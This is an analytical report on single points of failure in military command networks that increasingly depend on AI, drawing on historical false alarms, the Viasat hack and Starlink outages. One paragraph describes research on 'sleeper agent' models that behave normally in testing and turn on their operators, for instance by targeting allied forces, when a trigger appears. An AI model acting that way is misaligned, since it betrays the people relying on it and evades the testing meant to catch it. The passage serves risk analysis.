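# Single points of failure in AI-dependent military command and communications, and how a fault could become a crisis

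## Command networks, AI tools and single points of failure

Command and control means the people, procedures and systems by which commanders learn what is happening and direct their forces. For most of the twentieth century it ran on radio calls, telephone lines, maps and staff officers. Armed forces now run much of it over data networks, and over the past decade they have been adding artificial intelligence (AI) to those networks. This software picks out vehicles in satellite images, merges reports from many sources, ranks possible targets and proposes plans. A single point of failure is a component, supplier, data source or person whose failure alone disables the whole system or makes it produce false information. As more steps of command depend on the same model, data centre or database, that shared component is more likely to become a single point of failure. The fear is that a fault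 there, at a tense moment, could lead to a fight between two states that neither chose.

Armed forces accept this risk mainly for speed, and because they collect more data than their staffs can read. Military Embedded Systems' *Connected combat* (2025), a trade-magazine article that rests mostly on contractors' statements, gives the standard example. An Army radar spots incoming missiles, and operators then spend minutes passing the warning by voice and secure channels to the Navy ships and Air Force interceptors that could help. The United States plans to remove that delay with Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a strategy to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services, and of its allies, in one network. Such a network delivers far more information than radio calls. Ron Fehlen of Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, wants to use AI to avoid "a room full of humans that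 has to go through it in detail".

Any judgement of the risk should also consider what militaries would lose by doing without AI. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads a Pentagon task force on generative AI, said that one of its tools cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The users were officials guarding the football World Cup, not troops in combat. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Harvard study-group paper by Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), predicts that AI will reduce mistaken targeting and describes warning systems that can pause an attack when civilians appear.

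### From sensor to order

The following case concerns one piece of information, a satellite image of a column of vehicles hidden under trees. It adapts a worked example by Rosen and Anderson-Samways in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on American military AI.

At the sensor stage, a satellite takes a picture and recognition software labels the shapes in it as vehicles. The Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017, applied neural networks to this job. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn of "brittleness", meaning that performance can drop quickly when conditions differ from the training data, even if a person would think the difference irrelevant. Their example is a targeting model that learned in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Such a model can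 mislabel a vehicle even when the camera works and the picture is sharp.

*Communications link.* The image travels by satellite relay, radio or cable, often into a commercial cloud. AI matters least here because the link relies mostly on ordinary network engineering, but every later step depends on the link. Enemies jam radio frequencies and cut cables. John Breitenbach of RTI, a company that sells software for connecting military systems, told Military Embedded Systems that cloud connections are "prime targets for adversaries".

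*Data fusion.* Software now combines the image with other material, such as intercepted calls between enemy officers and posts by civilians who have noticed military traffic. Ukraine has used a tool from the American company Palantir to combine commercial satellite pictures with classified intelligence, and Mishra and colleagues credit it with helping to liberate Kherson. Fusion depends on computing power and on the underlying databases, and some officials are deliberately reducing the number of databases. The US Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and delivers military supplies, wants "a single authoritative source of data" in place of various systems, its chief information officer says in MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). A single source eliminates contradictory records, but it also removes a chance to catch errors by comparing one record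 with another.

*Assessment.* A decision-support system is software that processes information and offers assessments or recommendations to a human who decides. In the memo's example, it produces a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to nearby civilians. The model inside may belong to a commercial supplier. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, is reportedly part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for the US military. This step therefore depends on a contract as well as hardware.

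*Commander.* An officer, with a military lawyer at hand, reviews the options and decides whether to authorise a strike. Formally, AI decides nothing at this step. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the human role is smaller than it looks, because such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it" and because people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias). This step depends on a person having the time, and some independent means, to question the list.

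*Order.* The analyst asks for ways to strike, and the system pairs aircraft with munitions. When new intelligence suggests the column is about to move, the system revises the options to use only aircraft already nearby and displays a note that their bomb has a larger blast radius. The approved order then goes out over the network. If it uses the same link that brought in the image, losing that link cuts off both the commander's view and the means to give orders.

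The unit at the end of the path, such as an aircrew, receives the coordinates, acts and reports back, and its report starts the path again. Some units carry their own AI. The Russian Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target, reportedly has AI-based targeting. Units at the front have the worst connections on the path, so it matters what they can do when the network fails.

### The Pentagon's AI strategy and GenAI.mil

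On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, sent senior leaders a memorandum setting out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense. He ordered an "AI-first" force and launched seven projects. One, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it, so the project covers most of the path just described.

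Several of Hegseth's orders affect the risk of single points of failure. He wants the latest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and rapid updates at every level of command. This keeps forces current, but one flawed update could reach a great many users at about the same time. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review, so units have less reason to practise without it. Hegseth also told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system's goals match its operators' intentions. Programme managers, however, must require modular designs with open interfaces, so that another company can add or replace a component without the main contractor's help. If they enforce this, each supplier should be easier to replace.

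The most visible of the seven projects is GenAI.mil, a general AI platform for the department's roughly three million staff. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT in August 2026. The user figures all come from officials promoting the platform, and they conflict. Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reports over a million unique users after two months. In June Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, claimed that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", according to DefenseScoop (2026). In September his deputy undersecretary James Mazol said that 1.7 million people had ever used the platform and about half a million used it almost daily, according to Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. That same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than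 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure larger than Mazol's total. A cautious reading is half a million regular users, which is still far more than the 80,000 or so people in the department who used generative AI before.

These numbers measure office use more than dependence in combat. The platform began on unclassified networks, for paperwork, planning and logistics, and a general who lost a drafting assistant could still control a division. But in May the department signed agreements with eight companies to bring AI to its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, and Mazol told the same September conference that the most advanced models would spread to the secret and top-secret networks. Smith (2026), in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*, reports that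 Michael has called warfighting the main focus of the department's AI work. In June the Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO (2026), announced the transfer of its search engine for department policy to the platform. The head of that office, Cameron Stanley, is worried about computing power. "We don't have the capacity", Harper quotes him as saying, referring to industry as well as the Pentagon. A shortage of computing power would slow every tool that runs on the same machines.

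### Shared causes and tight coupling

Lopez writes in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that with three models on GenAI.mil, users can get "a first, second and third opinion". How well this protects users when one model fails depends on what the three share. All of them sit behind one portal, and if it goes down, a user who relies on it loses access to all three. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent components at once.

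A little arithmetic shows how much a shared cause can matter. The numbers here are invented for illustration and describe no real network. Suppose a headquarters has two communications links, and each is down 1% of the time. If the links fail independently, both are down together 1% of 1% of the time, or 0.01%, which is a little under an hour a year. Now suppose that a tenth of each link's failures come from something that hits both, such as a power cut at a building they share. Write $p$ for the chance that one link is down and $\beta$ for the share of its failures with a common cause. The chance that both are down is then approximately

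$$P = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

The first term is the probability that a shared cause disables both links at once, and the second is the probability that the links fail separately at the same time. With $p = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.000081. Both links are therefore down about 0.108% of the time, or about nine and a half hours a year, nearly eleven times the figure for independent links.

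Over nine-tenths of that total comes from the shared cause, so separating the links helps more than adding another. A third link of the same kind, exposed to the same power cut, would reduce the chance of total loss only from 0.108% to about 0.100%. Moving one of the two existing links to another building, so that only one failure in a hundred has a common cause, would reduce it to about 0.02%. In practice, however, nobody knows $\beta$. Two services with different names may rent space in the same data centre or run the same software library, and the customer may find out only when both stop.

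In a cascade, a failure in one part causes failures in the parts that depend on it. If a data centre goes down and its users all switch to a second one, the second may fail under the load, even though nothing was wrong with it beforehand.

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he began after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are "normal" in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot readily see. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack and few substitutes, so a fault spreads before anyone can work out what it is. By "normal" Perrow meant that these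 accidents result from the way the system is built, not that they are frequent, and that operators cannot prevent them all, however careful they are. Extra safety devices may even make things worse, since each adds connections of its own.

Command networks with AI in them seem to fit his description. Models whose workings are partly opaque add to the complexity, and tighter coupling is close to being the purpose of adding AI. When radio operators relayed warnings, the minutes this took delayed the response to a true warning but might also have given someone time to question a false one.

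Perrow has had serious critics. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers in the 1980s and found that crews ran a complex, tightly coupled system with remarkably few accidents. The crews achieved this through overlapping checks, constant training and a rule that let even the most junior sailor on deck halt flying. Good organisation can therefore offset much of the risk that comes from complexity and tight coupling. But those crews rehearsed every day with equipment they knew well, and a force that replaces its AI models soon after each new public release may struggle to become as familiar with them.

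### Silence, falsehood and capture

The danger of a fault depends heavily on whether anyone notices it. The mildest kind is silence, when information stops arriving. Engineers have good remedies for this, and Breitenbach lists sending data over several paths, storing it while links are down and filling in the gaps afterwards. Silence can still mislead when nobody recognises it, because a screen showing no missiles may mean that there are none or that the radar has failed.

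Falsehood means that wrong information arrives and appears correct. The cause may be an outdated database, a model used in unfamiliar terrain or an enemy who feeds false signals to a sensor. Spare links do not help, because they deliver the same false report twice, and seeing it on two screens may make an officer more confident in it. A second source helps if it obtained its information in a different way.

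Capture means that an intruder controls the system and can choose whether to silence it or make it send false information, and when. The intruder may not need to be present at the time. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe "sleeper agents", models altered to behave normally in testing and turn against their operators when a particular trigger appears, for example by targeting allied forces. Researchers have produced this and the other technical failures listed in the memo in experiments with advanced models. Rosen and Anderson-Samways plausibly infer that such failures would also occur in military operations, but they don't document a case.

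Any of these faults can contribute to a crisis through accidental or inadvertent escalation, which strategists treat as distinct. Accidental escalation comes from an act nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised launch. Inadvertent escalation comes from a deliberate act whose effect on the adversary was not foreseen. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a hypothetical case that could lead to either. An armed AI system patrolling a tense border mistakes warning shots for an attack. If it returns fire by itself, the escalation is accidental. If it recommends firing and an officer agrees, the escalation is inadvertent, because the officer believes the act is self-defence while the other side sees an unprovoked attack. Requiring human approval would therefore prevent the accidental escalation in this case, but not the inadvertent one.

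A loss of communications can do the same without a shot being fired. A commander who loses satellite contact during a standoff may conclude that the enemy is cutting his communications before a strike, and put his forces on alert. The enemy did nothing to the satellites and sees only the alert. More time would let both sides find the fault, but Mishra and colleagues worry that relying heavily on AI in decisions leaves less time for diplomacy. Time is shortest in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack, support the decision and carry orders to nuclear forces, where a leader may have only minutes to judge whether a warning is real.

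## Failures before AI: NORAD's false alarms and Flight 752

Officers had to judge false warnings several times long before warning systems used machine learning. The causes were faulty telephone lines, test software, a cheap chip, sunlight on clouds and a badly aligned radar. Governments later investigated most of these cases or released papers about them, so readers can follow a single fault through a command system almost minute by minute.

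### Dead lines to Colorado, November 1961

In 1961 the US Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, relied for warning on the radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) at Thule in Greenland and Clear in Alaska. Engineers expected links to fail, so they gave each site two separate routes to Colorado Springs, home of NORAD, the North American air defence command. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force study, describes these routes. One route from Thule ran by submarine cable to Newfoundland and then overland through New York, Georgia and Texas. The other bounced radio signals off the lower atmosphere to Baffin Island and on to Labrador. Clear had a similar pair. But all four routes ended in Colorado Springs, where NORAD's computers passed the warning information on to SAC's headquarters near Omaha.

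One morning late that autumn, at about 5 a.m. during the Berlin crisis, lights in SAC's underground command post signalled a problem with BMEWS. Officers tried to call Colorado Springs and found the lines dead. They knew that an attacker would probably destroy the radars first. General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, ordered every bomber on alert to taxi to the runway with its hydrogen bombs aboard. The lines came back a little over four minutes after they failed, and his staff learned that there had been no attack. They let the bombers keep moving to be safe, and 12½ minutes after the order, half of SAC's bombers were ready to take off. Fryklund (1962) reported the incident in *4-Minute Nightmare*, published in the Washington Star the following April, once the Pentagon had stopped keeping it secret.

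The design was at fault because the back-up lines all ran together at one point, where the trouble occurred. In the previous section's formula, the designers had assumed a β near zero, but it was much higher. Their confidence also made the alarm worse. Because duplicate circuits were supposed to make a total failure impossible, officers who saw one had more reason to suspect an attack.

Later accounts add details that are harder to confirm. Disaster-Wise (2014), a blog, dates the outage to 24 November, places it at a microwave relay on Black Forest Road near Colorado Springs and attributes it to a telephone technician. *Threatening Coincidence*, published by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, attributes it to an AT&T switch and says a bomber crew settled the matter by contacting one of the radar sites directly. Fryklund mentions no such contact, and Ray omits the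 outage. Mental Floss says SAC also lost contact with a radar in England, but that station did not open until 1963.

### Test data on live screens, November 1979

By 1979 NORAD ran its warning system on a computer network called 427M, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. On 9 November, screens there, at Strategic Air Command and at the Pentagon's command centre falsely showed a mass Soviet missile attack. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war took off without the president or the defense secretary on board. The fullest account is *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), by the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains and publishes declassified documents.

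Officials first told reporters that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The Archive calls this a distortion, because software that simulated a Soviet attack was testing the 427M computers and its output somehow crossed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, likewise wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that test data had entered the live computers inadvertently. The Air Force therefore fixed the problem without fully explaining it, by building a separate test centre for $16 million so that nobody would need to test software on the live system again.

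Officers found the error by directly checking the satellites and radars, which had detected no launches. According to a later posting by the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles and eight minutes passed before NORAD reached its assessment, rather than the six minutes given in press reports at the time.

According to Robert Gates, later defense secretary, one of these alarms led to a famous 3 a.m. call to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, told him that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980, which seems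 more likely. The 1979 alarm came in mid-morning, Washington time, while the June alarm began before 2:30 a.m. and produced false missile counts full of twos, like those in the story. Odom also wrote that he had listened in on the June conference call. Gates, who heard the story from Brzezinski, may have merged two alarms.

The 1979 alarm lasted a few minutes, but it led to a diplomatic quarrel at a time when US-Soviet relations were already getting worse. Word of it reached Moscow, probably through American newspapers, and on 14 November the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by reports that nobody had told America's top leaders at the time. The administration replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable", wording that Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser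 on the Soviet Union, thought gratuitously insulting. Shulman also noted that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending a filler message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In the spring of 1980, a chip in a multiplexer, the device that put NORAD's finished analysis into message form, began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how this misled the other command posts but not NORAD. The analysis inside Cheyenne Mountain was correct, and only the outgoing messages were false. NORAD's staff had no display of those messages, so they could not see what SAC and the Pentagon were receiving.

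An early sign came on 28 May. According to a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to Carter, published by the National Security Archive, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds while another command post's showed 9,000. NORAD began a technical investigation, but nobody raised an alert. The fault returned early on 3 June. The times below are Eastern, and the official records differ by about a minute.

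| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 eighteen seconds later. SAC phones NORAD, which has no sign of a launch. |
| 02:27 | SAC's duty controller sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines. |
| 02:28–02:29 | NORAD reports all clear. SAC's screen clears, and the crews shut down their engines but stay aboard. |
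| 02:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles. |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles. |
| 02:39–02:40 | The Pentagon's duty officer opens a conference call between command posts. NORAD assesses the data as false. |
| 02:49 | He raises the call to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders. |
| 02:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off. |
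| 02:57–02:58 | The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert. |

Staff at the command posts told the senators that they had recognised the data as false within minutes, for three reasons. SAC and the Pentagon also received some data straight from satellites and radars, and those displays were empty. The counts followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and they differed from one post to another.

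The officers understood the situation, yet the alert lasted 33 minutes because their checklists kept it going. Hart and Goldwater explain that the duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no danger. But such a conference automatically set off protective measures, and the Pacific aircraft took off some ten minutes after NORAD had first assessed the data as false.

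NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration, hoping to reproduce the fault. It recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and SAC again sent crews to start their engines, although everyone had known for three days that the system was producing false counts. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, records that this time officers handled the alarm without a threat assessment conference. SAC still took 17 minutes to end its alert. NORAD switched to a back-up computer, and contractors eventually identified the chip, which cost 46 cents. Even then, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspect circuit fail again in tests.

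Besides fixing the chip, NORAD's engineers changed the filler message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, wrote programs to compare each outgoing message with the information behind it, and gave staff a display of what they were transmitting. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. GAO traced the failure to the missing checks on outgoing messages. It called the communications segment the most critical part of 427M because everything passed through it. The segment had a second computer running as a back-up, but it was meant to take over when the main one stopped, and in June the main one kept running and sent false messages. In September 1985, GAO testified that false warnings were still occurring despite the repairs.

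### Stanislav Petrov and the Soviet satellites, September 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from new Soviet warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Ground radars, which could have confirmed an attack only some minutes later, detected nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the glow of rocket engines. Tensions were high that month because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people.

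Petrov is not the only source for the alarm itself. Yuri Votintsev, the retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, described it publicly in the 1990s. But the account of Petrov's reasoning comes from his own testimony, most of it given years later. He said that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he distrusted a system rushed into service, and that he had been only about half sure. The evidence doesn't establish that he alone prevented a nuclear war, as is often claimed. He had no authority to launch anything, and if he had reported an attack, his superiors might have waited for the radars. He did, however, report a false alarm before the radars could confirm that it was one.

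### Flight 752, January 2020

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people aboard. A few hours earlier Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in revenge for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani, and its air-defence crews were expecting a counter-attack. The authorities had left the airspace open, and several other airliners had taken off safely that morning.

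Iran's civil aviation investigators concluded in their final report, in March 2021, that the crew of a Tor, a mobile missile launcher with its own radar, had moved it a short distance during the night and failed to realign it with north. Every target therefore appeared on the operator's screen more than 100 degrees away from its true direction. An airliner climbing out of Tehran's main airport appeared to be approaching the capital from the south-west. The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through. His orders forbade him to fire without approval, but he fired within about a minute of first detecting the aircraft, and fired a second missile about half a minute later.

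Canada, which lost 55 citizens, published its own forensic report that June. Its team had no access to the launcher, the crew or Iran's military records, so it could not confirm the misalignment. It found no evidence that anyone had planned the shooting, but it did not accept that a misaligned radar and a lost message were enough to explain the shooting, since the operator also had the target's height, speed and climb. The team put much of the responsibility on the commanders and officials who, with poor safeguards in place, had kept civilian flights moving past nervous missile crews. The Iranian investigators were civilians who depended on the armed forces for the military part of their account, so that part warrants some caution.

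Nobody found this error in time. Iran blamed a technical fault in the aircraft for three days before admitting on 11 January that its forces had fired the missiles.

### Independent checks or luck

After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, Brown told Carter that more might come but that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible act. Hart and Goldwater agreed that the machines had failed and the people had judged correctly. A good deal of evidence supports them. In both years, officers checked sensor data that the fault had not affected, and it correctly showed no attack. The forces' reactions were also reversible. In 1961, SAC's bombers would have turned back even after takeoff unless they received a further order, and Fryklund's sources estimated that this left at least two hours for checking.

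Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, challenged this view in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He tested Perrow's theory of normal accidents against the work on high-reliability organisations, such as the carrier crews, using the history of American nuclear forces. That history seemed a hard case for Perrow because there had been no accidental nuclear war, but Sagan found a long series of near-accidents that Perrow's theory explained better.

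One false alarm occurred on 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. Radar operators in New Jersey told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. They had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. Other radars that should have been able to check the report were not working. NORAD realised the report was false when no explosion followed. In 1979, simulated data reached live screens again. Sagan argued that military organisations learn badly from such events because they have reputations to protect. Blaming a 46-cent chip or a careless technician is more comfortable than blaming the design of the system.

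Sagan also stressed timing, suggesting that the outcome might have been worse if a false alert had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Such a coincidence was plausible. On 15 March 1980, less than three months before the chip failed, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles in an exercise, and one appeared for a while to be heading for the United States. If that launch had come on the night of 3 June, the direct sensor displays would have shown missiles, and the staff would have lost their best reason to doubt the alert.

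Todd La Porte, one of the carrier researchers, replied in 1994 that Sagan had attacked a straw man. He and his colleagues had described how a few unusual organisations avoid disaster, and had never promised that good management would make every dangerous system safe. This is a fair objection to how Sagan framed the debate, but it does not refute his cases.

The absence of a war does not prove that the alarms carried little risk. If every alarm has the same independent chance $q$ of ending in war, the chance of surviving $n$ alarms is $(1-q)^n$. Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences for 1979 and 1980. Even if $q$ were 53%, all four would end peacefully about one time in twenty, so those four cannot rule out a very high risk. They also count 147 conferences over 18 months at which officers weighed a possible threat to North America. Applying the same calculation to these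 lowers the upper limit on $q$ to about 2%, which would still be an appalling risk at roughly a hundred alarms a year. The true figure was presumably far lower, but peaceful outcomes alone cannot show that. The calculation also treats all alarms as equally dangerous, when real alarms are not, and most of these came in calm weeks.

The details of each case are better evidence than the tally. The June 1980 false alarms were caught mainly because staff had independent data and used it within minutes. Luck played a larger part in Petrov's case, because another officer on the same shift might have reported an attack. In 1961, the four minutes ended when the lines came back, by Fryklund's account, and the main safeguard was that Power had chosen an order he could take back. The crew that shot down Flight 752 had no second source in use, had no contact with their commanders, and took an action they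 could not reverse. Their last safeguard was the rule against firing without approval, and it depended on the same operator who had misread the target.

Even a reversible precaution can alarm the other side. In 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their screens and go on alert themselves. An official said only that he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as America's.

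### What carries over to systems using AI

Several of the practical lessons apply to AI almost unchanged. Testing on live equipment is as dangerous with a language model as it was with 427M, and the temptation to do it will grow if forces replace their models as often as the Pentagon's 2026 strategy requires. Just as NORAD added a display of its own outgoing messages, staff whose reports are condensed by an AI tool should be able to see the version that reaches their commander. Most importantly, the direct sensor feeds were valuable in 1980 because they bypassed NORAD's processing. A force that runs every feed through the same model loses that protection, even if it installs more screens.

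These cases also involved helpful accidents that AI might remove. The faulty chip produced absurd numbers that differed between command posts, which gave the staff two of their three reasons for doubt. A model that misreads a satellite image can produce a believable report with a location, a count and a confidence level, and every headquarters using that model may receive the same report. Petrov could reason that five missiles made no sense as a first strike, but an AI-written assessment might include an explanation for such a small attack.

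Faults in the older systems were not always easy to find. NORAD never reproduced the 1979 failure exactly, and the chip worked perfectly when engineers tested it. Even so, the engineers could see where the design lacked a check and add one. When a neural network fails, engineers can retrain it on the case it got wrong, but they may not learn which other cases it would get wrong.

AI might also have prevented the downing of Flight 752. Software that compared the Tor's radar picture with the morning's departures could have noticed that an airliner was missing from its expected position and that an unknown target had appeared where no flight was due. It could then have warned the crew to check the system's alignment. Without the flight data, the same software would have relied on the false bearing and might have labelled the airliner a cruise missile faster than the operator did.

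NORAD and the other command posts held 3,703 routine conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, nearly seven a day, about events that turned out to be harmless. Though tedious, these conferences gave the staff on duty on 3 June long practice in doubting what their screens showed. An AI filter that removed most of those false indications would spare staff the tedium, but it would probably also leave them with less practice and more inclined to believe the alarms that got through.

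## Satellite links in Ukraine: a cyber attack, a software fault and an owner's decision

Ukraine's military communicates over satellite links that the country neither owns nor operates, whereas the engineers who traced NORAD's false alarms worked on equipment that their own government ran. Since 2022 Ukrainian forces have lost service on two commercial networks, Viasat's KA-SAT and SpaceX's Starlink. Hackers attacked KA-SAT. A software failure stopped Starlink, and on other occasions somebody with authority over the network apparently decided where, or how fast, Ukrainians could use it. A soldier with a dead terminal can't tell which of these has happened, and outsiders have sometimes needed weeks or years to find out.

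### The attack on KA-SAT, February 2022

The KA-SAT satellite provides internet service across Europe. Viasat, an American company, had bought it in 2021, but Skylogic, a subsidiary of the previous owner, still ran the part of the ground network that served households and firms. Ukrainian military and police units were also customers.

Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview*, published on 30 March 2022, describes two waves. Shortly after 5 a.m. in Kyiv on 24 February, as the Russian invasion began, modems inside Ukraine started flooding the network with malicious traffic, which pushed other modems offline. Technicians disconnected the modems sending the traffic, but more appeared. A much larger loss began a little over an hour later, when tens of thousands of modems across Europe dropped off the network within about 45 minutes and sent no requests to rejoin it.

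The intruder had come in through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that should let only authorised staff reach a company's internal network from outside. The intruder then reached the trusted segment from which operators managed the network, and sent a large number of modems what Viasat, quoted by Data Center Dynamics, called "legitimate, targeted management commands" at the same time. The commands overwrote key data in the modems' memory, so they could no longer connect. A factory could repair the modems, but replacing them was quicker, and Viasat and Skylogic shipped nearly 30,000 replacements, according to iTnews' *Misconfigured VPN behind destructive Viasat attack*.

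The satellite was unharmed, and government customers whose service Viasat managed directly kept their connections through it. The single point of failure was therefore the management network, which could send the same command to every modem it controlled. Most of what outsiders know comes from Viasat, a study at Johns Hopkins University and one researcher's examination of an attacked modem. Aerospace America notes that all three agree on how the attacker got in.

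Those modems also served customers far from the war. The German manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines, though the turbines kept generating power under automatic control. Thousands of households in France and elsewhere lost internet service.

By late March, unnamed American officials were blaming Russian military hackers, according to press reports listed in Steinbrecher's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, an entry in a legal database run by a NATO-accredited cyber centre. The European Union, Britain and the United States formally blamed Russia on 10 May, almost eleven weeks after the attack. Britain said the main target was probably the Ukrainian military.

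Accounts differ on how badly the attack hurt Ukrainian command, and the main source for both versions is Viktor Zhora, a deputy head of Ukraine's cyber-security agency. In March 2022 he spoke of a "huge loss in communications" at the start of the war. That September he told the journalist Kim Zetter that the military had used the satellite mainly as a back-up to land lines, most of which still worked. The later version is more specific and fits the fact that Ukrainian headquarters kept directing a defence on the day of the attack. But a government at war has reason to play down a weakness, and nobody outside the Ukrainian government has published a count of the units that lost contact.

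### The Starlink outage of July 2025

Two days after the KA-SAT attack, a Ukrainian minister publicly asked Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, for Starlink terminals, and the first arrived within days. By April 2025 Ukraine had received more than 50,000. Starlink uses thousands of satellites in low orbit, so losing a few has little effect, and its signal is hard to jam. But a brigade with ten terminals still depends on one network and the software that runs it.

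Starlink went down in Ukraine and many other countries on the night of 24 July 2025. Reuters' *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications* (2025) reports that Ukrainian units lost service for two and a half hours. "Starlink is down across the entire front," wrote Robert Brovdi, who commands the country's drone forces. When SpaceX's Michael Nicolls announced that service was mostly back, he blamed the outage on the "failure of key internal software services that operate the core network". Nobody has produced evidence against that explanation, but it comes only from the company.

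Ukrainians gave different accounts of the damage. Brovdi said that combat missions had continued without live video, according to Kohanets's *Global Starlink failure temporarily shuts down Ukraine's military comms*. Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications* quotes Oleksandr Dmitriev, founder of a system that gathers video from thousands of drone crews, who warned that without an internet connection the ability to fight is "practically gone" and called for local links that do not need one. Both accounts could be true, because a crew can finish an attack it has already planned even when its headquarters can no longer watch the result or send the next crew somewhere better. A longer outage would have tested Dmitriev's claim more severely. In another global failure that September, service began to return after a little over half an hour.

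American forces have had the same problem in tests. Jeans (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*, that an outage in August 2025 left about two dozen of the US Navy's unmanned boats drifting off California for almost an hour. Officials realised they had hit a "single point of failure", he wrote. In tests that April, Starlink struggled to carry the data needed to control several boats and aircraft at once, though there was no outage. The Navy attributed this to "limitations under multiple-vehicle load" in a safety report reviewed by Reuters and quoted by MarineLink.

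### Access as the owner's decision

In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection as they approached the Russian fleet in Crimea. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered the coverage switched off. He then corrected himself, saying that coverage had never extended to Crimea, though the Ukrainians believed it did, and that Musk had refused an urgent request to enable it. Musk later wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war and conflict escalation" (quoted in Sullivan, Milligan and Pashankar, *US says Trump didn't order curbs on Ukraine's access to SpaceX's Starshield*).

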